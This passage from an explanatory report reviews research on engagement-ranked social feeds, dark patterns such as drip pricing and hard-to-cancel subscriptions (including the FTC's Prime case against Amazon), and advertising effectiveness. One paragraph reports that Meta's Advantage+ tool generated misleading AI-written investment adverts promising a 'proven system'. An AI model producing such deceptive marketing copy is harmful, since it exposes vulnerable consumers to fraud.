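The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to exploitation. Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall, but they liked its political choices less than the most recent posts from accounts they followed. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. If a quick survey answer counts as considered judgement, the political part of the feed comes close to exploitation as defined earlier, although nobody measured how much those particular tweets earned.

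The study has several limitations. The participants came from an online crowd-working site, and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They rated every tweet carefully, which people don't usually do while scrolling. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Readers may also misjudge an author's mood, but this is a minor concern because GPT-4's labels for the same tweets gave broadly the same results.

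### What if the feed showed what people say they want?

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were happier than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

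However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So asking people what they want might produce a more pleasant but more one-sided feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile and did not become more one-sided. They had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better, for example by finding civil posts from the other side.

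*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values they wanted to see in their feeds, then ranked posts accordingly. The resulting order did not correlate with that of the engagement feed. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a browser extension that does something similar. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, warns in it that the extension could end up merely echoing people's tastes.

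### Which kinds of engagement go wrong?

The 2026 study of X by Epstein and colleagues suggests that it matters which kinds of engagement a feed counts. They asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the users' feeds. They then correlated three things with each user's own ranking of the values, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

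Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30), but the ones the algorithm promoted went slightly against those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was very slightly positive.

Users' behaviour may explain this. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies barely did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People apparently like what they agree with and reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but a weight of up to 27 would greatly increase their influence on the ranking. An angry reply would then bring more posts like the one that provoked it, which would draw more angry replies.

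Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data on individual behaviour are also thin, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over a single day. If they are right, the problem is more that feeds treat a quarrel as a sign of interest than that they use engagement.

The people who engage with posts may also be unrepresentative of the people who read them. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that those dismissing political opponents got more likes and retweets than those engaging with them constructively. When the researchers showed senators' tweets to a broader sample of Americans, people if anything preferred the constructive ones. This gap could arise without anyone acting against their own judgement, if a combative minority did most of the liking and the feed ranked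 posts as though everyone shared their taste.

### Does ranking change people's attitudes?

A feed can be full of hostile posts without making its readers more hostile. Experiments that change real feeds have produced mixed results, which depend a good deal on what the researchers changed and measured. Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political party, often with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate how warm they feel towards each party from 0 to 100.

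The clearest effects come from targeting particular posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as it loaded, with a language model identifying posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed such posts down for some users and added more for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study. Those who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

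Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 US election, they changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five groups each got a different alternative ranking. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another mixed in news from reliable outlets of varied politics.

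Across all five versions, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change undoes roughly two and a half years of growth. The effect is still small, at 0.027 standard deviations on their overall index, and only just statistically significant. Seven of the ten main outcomes they had committed in advance to checking showed no clear effect, including knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for political violence. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. But all five versions had effects in the same direction, and the size is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

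Replacing a platform's whole algorithm with a chronological feed tends to do less. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election did this and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that such experiments might start after the algorithm had already had its effect. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. A quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

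Switching the ranked feed on moved people in a conservative direction on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. It did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the parties. Switching the ranked feed off changed no political attitudes.

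Gauthier and colleagues also found that people who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. They think people keep following these accounts after the algorithm is off, which would explain why turning it off has so little effect. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study is also better evidence about X in 2023 than about engagement ranking in general, since a different platform might promote different politics. Changing somebody's mind about Ukraine is exploitation only if they would object to how it happened.

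An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, avoids some of this uncertainty because the researchers wrote the algorithms themselves. Northwestern University (2026) reports that William Brady's team assigned 2,000 people to an engagement-based, chronological or "diversified" feed for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement feed showed more moral outrage and more politics, and left people worse at judging the norms of their network. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that the diversified feed showed less from the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies too much, without filtering posts by content. People's experience of the platform remained positive.

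There is good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see, and reasonable evidence that the most hostile posts make people like their political opponents a little less. Evidence that ordinary feed algorithms have made whole populations more polarised is much weaker. None of these experiments can settle whether they have, because the experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians, journalists and everyone else keep posting whatever the existing algorithms promote.

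### What creators do about it

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond to ranking by engagement. Each creator can put effort into quality, which readers like, and clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but clickbait takes less effort. Readers ignore a post if they dislike its clickbait more than they value the rest of it, and the platform shows each reader the most engaging post that reader would accept.

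Here is a simple version with invented numbers, where Q is the amount of quality and C the amount of clickbait:

- benefit to the reader = 1 + Q − C
- engagement = Q + C
- cost to the creator = 10Q + C hours of work

A creator who wants an engagement of 3 could produce three units of quality and no clickbait, which takes 30 hours. Using one unit of quality and two of clickbait takes only 12 hours. The reader's benefit is then exactly zero, just enough to keep them from leaving. Adding only clickbait would drive the reader away, so the quickest way to reach an engagement of 5 is to add one unit of each. That makes two units of quality and three of clickbait, which takes 23 hours.

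Quality and clickbait therefore rise together. Readers tolerate more clickbait when the content is good, and creators respond by adding more. Carefully researched videos with silly thumbnails may be a familiar example.

Making clickbait harder to produce can therefore reduce quality. Suppose a creator will spend up to 23 hours of work to win an audience, and the platform makes each unit of clickbait take 5 hours instead of 1. The same 23 hours now produce only 1.2 units of quality and 2.2 of clickbait. Quality falls because each unit of clickbait uses more of the creator's time, and because a creator who makes less clickbait needs less quality to make up for it.

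Readers might even be better off with random recommendations. If posts are recommended at random, creators gain nothing from effort, so they produce neither quality nor clickbait. Readers get a benefit of 1 from these plain posts and 0 from the elaborate ones. Immorlica and colleagues also show that, when readers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality would. A platform that ranks by engagement could therefore be hurting itself, but it would need a way to measure quality to find out.

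In the model, readers can tell how good a post is before they open it, but real clickbait works largely because readers can't. If they found out only afterwards, they could end up worse off than if they hadn't opened the post, and creators would have less reason to add quality.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in the data from the Twitter audit, using likes as a measure of quality and the author's anger as a measure of clickbait. Angrier tweets did get more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, because if anger itself attracts likes, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than others.

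### The case for trusting engagement

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict behaviour, and that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who asks for serious journalism and then watches football clips all evening might really prefer football. On this view, engagement is the more accurate measure of what people want, and the surveys mostly show how they would like to see themselves.

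Several of the results above support this. When surveyed, users in the Twitter audit rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall. Likes and reposts on X fit people's stated values. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down their use of X than those who stayed on the chronological one. The alternatives to engagement ranking that Stray and colleagues tested made people's reported experiences slightly worse on average, mainly because of two versions, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting stereotypes of the two parties. The version with added news was also one of the best at reducing polarisation, so users may not enjoy changes that are good for politics.

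Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with the idea that engagement always favours hostility. Perhaps feeds mostly select for politics, and hostility comes along with it. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which the political tweets chosen by the algorithm were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, though the two studies measured different things a year and a half apart.

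The time limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment are harder to reconcile with the defence. Setting a limit is a choice rather than a survey answer, so anyone who trusts choices has to count it too. The same person may decide at breakfast to use an app for half an hour and at midnight to carry on, and engagement data record the second choice far more often than the first. Anyone making the defence would also have to explain why, for political posts, people favour one feed in their answers but spend their time on the other. Vanity could be part of the reason, since few people like to admit that they enjoy a fight, but it would not explain why readers also reported feeling angrier.

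Engagement seems to be evidence of value, but how strong that evidence is depends on the type of engagement and the subject. A repost is decent evidence that somebody values a post, while a reply to a political insult is poor evidence, and another ten minutes of scrolling at midnight is hard to interpret.

Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and include the prediction in the ranking, and that this can make users more likely to return. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, so predictions based on them are harder to make, and engagement still dominates the rankings. A platform may also fear losing users' time to rivals if it changes its ranking, although use doesn't always fall. The alternative rankings in the experiment by Stray and colleagues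 reduced daily use per person by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X.

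## What do sellers gain from hidden fees, pressure and hard-to-cancel subscriptions?

Shops and subscription services charge their customers directly, so researchers can compare two versions of a page and measure how much more money one brings in. This is hard to do for any one design in a feed, because users give their attention rather than money.

### Fees that appear at checkout

In drip pricing, the seller advertises a base price and adds compulsory fees later in the purchase. This exploits anchoring and people's tendency to stick with what they have already chosen.

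*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed a field experiment on StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events. StubHub charged buyers a fee of 15% of the ticket price, plus any delivery cost, and had included it in every price on the site since January 2014. For about ten days in August 2015, a random half of its American visitors saw prices without the fee until they reached the checkout. The experiment covered several million users.

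Visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more than those who saw full prices from the start. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, which together account for nearly all of the increase (1.141 × 1.054 ≈ 1.20). Late-fee buyers also chose better seats, and were especially likely to choose the first four rows. The effect on a given buyer's spending was probably larger than 5.4%, because the average includes less keen buyers whom the design drew in and who presumably chose cheaper tickets.

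Suppose a fan is willing to spend $100. If prices include the fee, she picks a ticket that its seller listed at $87, which comes to $100 with the fee. If the fee is hidden, she picks one listed at $100, and the total at checkout is $115. If she pays, and the better view is worth an extra $6 to her (an invented figure), she is $9 worse off, while StubHub and the ticket's seller share an extra $15. The extra revenue therefore overstates the harm to buyers, because they get a better view for the extra money.

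The buyer could also go back and choose again, since she sees the full price before paying. Visitors in the late-fee group were 19% more likely to select a ticket but 45% less likely to complete the purchase at the last step. Fewer than a quarter went back to look at other tickets. Those who did had to work out the fee on each new listing or go to the checkout to see it.

Experience protected buyers only a little. Hiding the fee still raised spending by 15% among people who had recently visited the site ten times or more. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase, and people who had already seen fees shown this way spent as much as people seeing it for the first time.

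Both groups in the experiment were buying from the same stock of tickets. If showing fees late only made people buy sooner, those buyers could have left fewer tickets for the other group. An earlier StubHub experiment avoided this problem by assigning whole events, showing full prices for 33 of 99 soccer matches in 2012. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.076).

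Hiding a fee does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began a purchase, but more also dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out. This is possibly because cinema customers have already settled on one film at one price, while StubHub visitors are choosing among hundreds of seats and can easily move to a more expensive one.

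### Pressure and obstruction

Other designs rely on people's habit of choosing the most prominent option and reading no more than they need to. They may also make it tiring to refuse. In the phone-bill example, the seller could take up to the value of the time and effort the customer would spend checking. Obstruction lets the seller take more because it makes the charge harder to avoid.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested such designs on large samples of American adults. Participants filled in what looked like an ordinary survey about privacy. Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains that these questions were decoys for the real test at the end, an offer of a paid data-protection service of doubtful value. Each participant saw one of three versions:

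- The control version had plain buttons to accept or decline.
- The mild version recommended accepting and put refusal behind "other options", where people had to state that they did not want to protect their data.
- The aggressive version added further screens of information, with a timer that kept people from skipping them.

In the control group, 11.3% accepted, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group. The aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, but the mild version did not, even though it more than doubled acceptance. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. A firm could therefore use mild pressure to take more from less educated customers and receive few complaints.

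Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the price, and found that a higher monthly charge did not noticeably reduce acceptance when the page used dark patterns. This is good evidence that people were not weighing up the service, since those who were would have been less willing to pay the higher price.

A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims that other people were signing up had moderate effects, and messages telling people to act now had none. *Dark patterns in online shopping* found that every design it tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse, but its participants only imagined buying something. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants didn't end up paying for anything either, so the size of the effect in a real shop is uncertain.

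### Subscriptions people forget

Automatic renewal is a convenient default for people who want the service, but it also keeps payments going after they have stopped wanting it.

A company's records show who is paying for a subscription, but not who still wants it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, addressed this by studying what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card, for example because the old one has expired. A subscription normally renews if the customer does nothing, but in the month the card is replaced, the company often can't charge the customer, and the subscription ends unless they enter new card details.

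Einav and colleagues studied ten subscription services using data from a large payment card network. They found much higher cancellation rates in months when subscribers' cards were replaced. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, which summarises an earlier draft of their paper, follows people whose cards were replaced a year after they subscribed. The share still subscribing drops sharply in that month, then falls at its earlier, slower rate to about 35% after two years.

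Einav and colleagues fitted two models to this pattern, one in which people do not notice the payments and one in which cancelling is a nuisance. They estimate that these obstacles roughly double sellers' revenue on average. For example, if subscribers pay $10 a month, want the service for ten months and take another ten to cancel, each brings in $200 instead of $100. In the 2023 draft of their paper, the estimated gain ranged from 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

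The estimate holds the number of initial subscribers fixed. If people foresaw that they would forget to cancel, some would never sign up, and the seller's gain would be smaller. A lapsed subscription also doesn't prove that the subscriber no longer wanted it, because some people may have just put off entering their new card number.

In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but argues that it is unclear how bad this is, because that depends on why they don't cancel. Someone who knows about a $10 charge and keeps putting off the two minutes it takes to cancel loses money each month but could stop at any time, whereas someone who has forgotten the charge has no reason to act.

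### How Amazon sold Prime

The most detailed public account of how a company manages such designs comes from a lawsuit over Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery, video and other services. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and subscription fees brought in $25 billion annually. Amazon settled before a verdict, so the details below about its screens and internal discussions are mostly FTC allegations, though much of the material quotes Amazon's own documents.

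Most people who joined Prime did so while buying something else. At checkout, many met a page with a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, which became a paid membership after 30 days unless the customer cancelled. The trial began even if the shopper then abandoned the order. The complaint identifies six types of dark pattern:

| Type | How it works | Example from Prime |
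|---|---|---|
| Forced action | Users must do something before they can continue | Shoppers had to accept or decline Prime before they could finish buying |
| Interface interference | Some information gets far more prominence than the rest | "Free" was in large type, the price and renewal terms in small print |
| Misdirection | One option distracts from another | A big button joined Prime and a small blue link declined it |
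| Confirmshaming | The wording makes refusal feel foolish | The link read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" |
| Sneaking | The page hides or delays relevant facts | The order total left out the price of Prime |
| Obstruction | Extra steps discourage an action | Cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks |

Amazon named its membership cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and used it in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023. A customer had to find the membership page and click "End Membership", which led to a page reviewing the benefits they had used. The next page offered other payment plans. The last page had five buttons, and only the bottom one cancelled at once. On a phone the process took eight pages. Joining took one or two clicks. FTC staff found that customer service agents had to send callers to Iliad, even though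 the agents could have cancelled for them.

Amazon knew that people were joining Prime by accident. It surveyed customers who cancelled, and some said they had never meant to sign up (the number is blacked out in the public version of the complaint). Designers repeatedly proposed "clarity" improvements. In 2018 they tested a button that said it started a free trial, a plain "No Thanks", and a price outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division dropped the project. In 2019 Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president, told the division to make the page clearer only if this did not hurt sign-ups. Amazon introduced similar changes in September 2020. Subscriber numbers fell again, Prime looked likely to miss its financial targets, and in December executives decided to reverse the changes.

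These decisions followed from what Amazon measured. It judged the Prime division by its number of subscribers, and a separate design department partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, so the two disagreed about the same page. According to a 2020 memo, the experiments measured sign-ups and compared new pages with the existing one. Any clearer page was therefore bound to look like a failure, because the existing page's sign-ups included people who thought they were choosing a delivery speed.

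An A/B test can select a harmful design without anyone intending it, but managers can't use that excuse once employees have told them what the design is doing. According to the complaint, Neil Lindsay, who then ran Prime, answered a question about dark patterns by saying that people who joined unknowingly would see how good the programme was and stay. Some probably did, but others could go through several billing cycles without using any benefits, according to an internal memo.

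On 17 September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Stipulated Final Order*, 2025). The judge left the question of whether cancelling was "simple", as the law requires, to be decided at trial (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). The two sides settled on 25 September, when the trial had barely begun.

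Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each, slightly less than three monthly payments. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms prominently, and let people cancel easily, the same way they joined. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that the settlement lasts ten years, that Grandinetti was dropped from the case, and that Amazon maintained it had always followed the law. The total payment equals about a tenth of one year's subscription fees. The public record doesn't show whether it exceeds what Amazon gained from the designs, because the relevant figures are blacked out.

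### How common are dark patterns?

In early 2024, consumer protection officials from 27 authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. The FTC reported that nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern and nearly 67% used more than one. The most common types were sneaking and interface interference. A parallel review by GPEN (2024), a network of privacy regulators, found at least one deceptive design on 97% of 1,010 websites and apps.

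These figures probably make the problem look more uniform than it is. The officials did not sample the internet at random, and the consumer review looked only at subscription sellers, for whom such designs are especially profitable. The officials recorded *possible* dark patterns without deciding whether any were illegal. The privacy review also counted long or difficult privacy policies, which are a nuisance but much less serious than Iliad. A 2019 automated scan of about 11,000 shopping websites by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on only about 11%, but it searched just the text of the pages and would have missed tricks that depend on colour or layout.

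None of these reviews measured how many people the designs caught or what it cost them. Strahilevitz (2022) points out in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a set of slides on the experiments, that the widespread use of dark patterns suggests they work but does not prove it. Some firms may simply be copying their competitors.

### Do friction and backlash protect customers?

Sellers can reasonably argue that some friction is useful. Someone who cancels Prime by mistake might lose free delivery just before Christmas, and a page listing the benefits could remind them of something they value. Amazon similarly argued that it had designed its practices to improve customers' experience, and that the law did not require it to promote cancellation, according to Catherine Hodder of the legal website FindLaw.

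Iliad as a whole is much harder to defend than a discount offer, which can help customers, or a single confirmation page, which would be enough to prevent most accidental cancellations. If Amazon had mainly wanted to prevent errors, it would have put the extra step at sign-up, where its own research showed that people were making them. An accidental subscription can also go on charging someone for months, whereas an accidental cancellation is easy to notice and reverse. The FTC alleges that Amazon measured Iliad's success by how many cancellations it prevented, which would count a customer who gave up in confusion as a success. Some customers left partway through because they thought they had already cancelled.

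The other defence is that firms which annoy their customers will lose them. Luguri and Strahilevitz's results partly support this. Out of 1,000 visitors, their aggressive design would sign up 419 and the mild one 258, a difference of 161. If each subscription is worth $30, the aggressive design earns an extra $4,830. But if a shop expects to make $100 from each visitor in future and the design drives away 5% of them, it loses $5,000. A company that doesn't expect its visitors to return wouldn't face that loss.

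The same reasoning offers little protection against milder designs, which produced no clear backlash. On StubHub, buyers who were shown the fee late in the purchase were 3.3% less likely than the others to stop using the site over the following year. Blake and colleagues caution against drawing much from this, because a first purchase also teaches people that the site is reliable. Among users who had logged in before the experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many came back. StubHub therefore had little reason to fear that showing fees late would drive customers away, especially as Ticketmaster and other ticket sites did the same.

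Backlash can also come too late to affect a decision. Amazon's designers warned about lost trust and, in one memo, proposed measuring the effect on trust and the brand instead of counting sign-ups. Damage to trust and the brand would have built up over years, whereas the drop in subscribers after September 2020 showed up within weeks.

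## How far does advertising exploit shortcuts, and how well does it work?

Amazon controlled the page where it sold Prime, but most advertisers have to reach people through another company's product, such as a search engine, a social network or, increasingly, a chatbot. That company decides which adverts each person sees, and it usually earns more when people respond to them.

### How an advert reaches a person

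An advertiser on a large platform first names a goal, such as clicks, app installations or purchases, and how much it will pay for each one. When somebody opens their feed, the platform's software predicts how likely that person is to do what each advertiser wants, much as a recommender system predicts likes and replies. An auction then ranks the adverts, roughly by

score = bid × predicted response rate

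which is what the platform can expect to earn from showing the advert once. Suppose two companies want clicks from the same person. One is a bank with an ordinary savings account, and the other promises to double people's money by Christmas. The numbers are invented.

| | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | €2.00 | 1% | €20 |
| "Double your money" | €0.60 | 4% | €24 |

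The misleading advert wins, although its bid is less than a third of the bank's. In a common type of auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The misleading advertiser therefore pays about 50 cents a click, because 40 clicks at 50 cents come to €20. The bank would have to bid more than €2.40 a click to win.

The same formula lets a small firm with a useful product beat a rich one with a dull product, and it spares people many adverts they don't care about. However, a response rate reflects mistakes as well as value, just as revenue does in an A/B test. Optimising for purchases instead of clicks would weed out adverts that only arouse curiosity, but a fraud that collects deposits would still score well. Platforms also adjust the scores for quality, partly because annoying adverts may drive users away in the long run.

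Software can also write the adverts. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at Reuters, tested the defences of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, by placing adverts that asked people if they wanted to make 10% a week on their money. That compounds to more than 14,000% a year. A Meta tool called Advantage+ suggested ten AI-generated variants, according to the Reuters articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Meta suggested running all ten and moving the money to whichever performed best. Horwitz declined because some of the claims were false.

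Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has talked about testing 4,000 versions of an advert this way. As with the shop's 100 web pages, testing more versions could make the winner worse for users.

### Television adverts for 288 brands

Much advertising barely affects what people buy. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television advertising affects sales of 288 large American brands of packaged goods. Companies advertise ice cream in summer, when people would buy more of it anyway, so comparing sales in weeks with more and less advertising would be misleading. But advertisers buy as much as 80% of television advertising well in advance, often in bulk, so the exact week and city in which an advert runs depends partly on which slots were free or cheap. After removing differences between shops, seasons and months, the researchers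 treated the remaining variation in advertising as close to random. They got nearly identical results by comparing counties on either side of a border between two television markets.

Shapiro and colleagues found that 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014% for the median brand. For two thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Doubling the median brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Reviews of earlier published studies had reported average effects above 0.15%, which would mean about 11% more sales from doubling advertising.

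Whether such small effects pay for themselves depends on the profit on each sale. Assuming brands keep 30 cents of every dollar customers spend, the median brand lost about 57 cents of each dollar it put into advertising, compared with not advertising at all. About a third of brands profited from advertising, but more than 80% would have made more money by advertising less in a typical week. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that brands may overspend because managers fear for their jobs if their campaigns turn out to be useless, or because managers trust the conventional wisdom that advertising works.

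These results count against the idea that advertisers can make people want whatever the advertisers choose. They also show that companies can spend billions for years on advertising that doesn't work, so its wide use doesn't prove that it works, just as with dark patterns. However, the study covers groceries that most shoppers have already tried, and adverts shown to everyone watching the same channel. Shapiro and colleagues think targeting individuals could bring better returns, though they note that earlier research on online advertising also found disappointing returns.

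### Adverts matched to personality

The psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported much larger effects in 2017. They ran real adverts on Facebook and matched the wording to the audience's personality, which they inferred from people's "likes". According to the British Psychological Society, adverts that matched people's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. In one test, an advert for a puzzle game offered introverts a way to wind down after a hard day. Introverts were 1.3 times as likely to click on it as on the company's usual advert, which promised "intense action", and 1.2 times as likely to buy.

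These are relative increases, and few people buy anything after seeing an advert. If 2 viewers in 10,000 would otherwise have bought the product, a 50% increase raises that to 3.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not shown the competing adverts to comparable people. Its software looks for the users most likely to respond to each advert, so each one reaches a different mix. Say half the audience loves puzzle games and clicks on any puzzle advert 3% of the time, while the rest click 1% of the time. If the software happens to show the first advert mostly to puzzle lovers (75%) and the second equally to both groups, the click rates are

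- first advert: 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 1% = 2.5%
- second advert: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.0%

The first seems 1.25 times as good, although nobody likes it any better than the second.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can undermine field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their own results. Their argument is more convincing where each of two adverts did better with its own intended audience, because the software would have had to favour a different advert in each group. It is less convincing for the puzzle game, where the evidence is that one advert beat another among introverts, because the calmer advert might have been better for everyone.

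The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) summarises research showing that platforms' own A/B tests of adverts are still not true randomised experiments, for the reason Eckles and colleagues gave. The same problem seems to have affected a 2026 field study, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, which used adverts to lead people who don't read the news to informative videos. The videos apparently left them better informed, but the researchers found signs that Meta's system had not distributed the adverts at random. They also could not rule out that the people who answered their questions were unusual to begin with.

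Companies should still use these tests if they only want to know which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings, according to research summarised by the American Marketing Association. A company can therefore profit from a combination of message and audience without knowing which of the two made the advert succeed.

### Adverts written by AI

Tailoring an advert's wording used to require a copywriter for each type of customer. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had a language model write iPhone adverts for different personalities. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone after reading the advert written for extraverts. For openness, the figure was $19, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.085). Nobody had to buy a phone, so the amounts may be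 too high.

Much of the research on political adverts also relies on what people say. For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), 2,851 people in Britain each rated how persuasive they found ten adverts. The researchers defend the method by citing a review in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size means the ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in those attitudes or intentions (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

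People may also remain susceptible when they know they are being targeted. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested political adverts that had run on Facebook in Britain. Some participants saw a pop-up warning about microtargeting before the targeted adverts, but those adverts kept their persuasive advantage.

These experiments suggest that matching has some effect, but they are poor evidence of exploitation. An introvert who buys a quiet puzzle game because an advert described it as quiet has probably found a game they like. To show exploitation, a study would have to follow buyers long enough to see whether they regretted the purchase.

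### Small effects, large profits and ruined customers

An advert that persuades very few viewers can still be profitable if the seller earns enough on each sale. Suppose an advert reaches ten million people at a cost of $10 per thousand, and one viewer in 10,000 buys the product because of it. The advert costs $100,000 and produces 1,000 sales, so it is profitable if the seller earns more than $100 on each sale before advertising costs.

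| | Tinned soup | Fake investment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the advertising | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People persuaded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seller's gain from each | $1 | $5,000 |
| Seller's total gain, before advertising | $1,000 | $5 million |

The soup company has wasted its money, like many of the brands on television, while the fraudster has made a profit of $4.9 million. Viewers lost an average of only 50 cents each, because 1,000 people lost $5,000 each and everyone else lost nothing. An experiment on 5,000 randomly chosen viewers would most likely include no victims, which would make the advert look harmless.

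Average effects are therefore a poor guide to the harm advertising does. Optimisation makes this worse, because software that looks for likely buyers tends to find the people who fall for the offer, even if the fraudster doesn't know who they are. Horwitz's test adverts reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen enquiries, or roughly one for every 500 people, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work.

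### When does more data help users?

Targeting can also direct people to products that suit them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, built an economic model to find out when it helps and when it harms. A platform sells a customer one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and the customer learns which by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", which means that they seem good for a while. One of the examples given is mobile games with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins. The argument has four steps:

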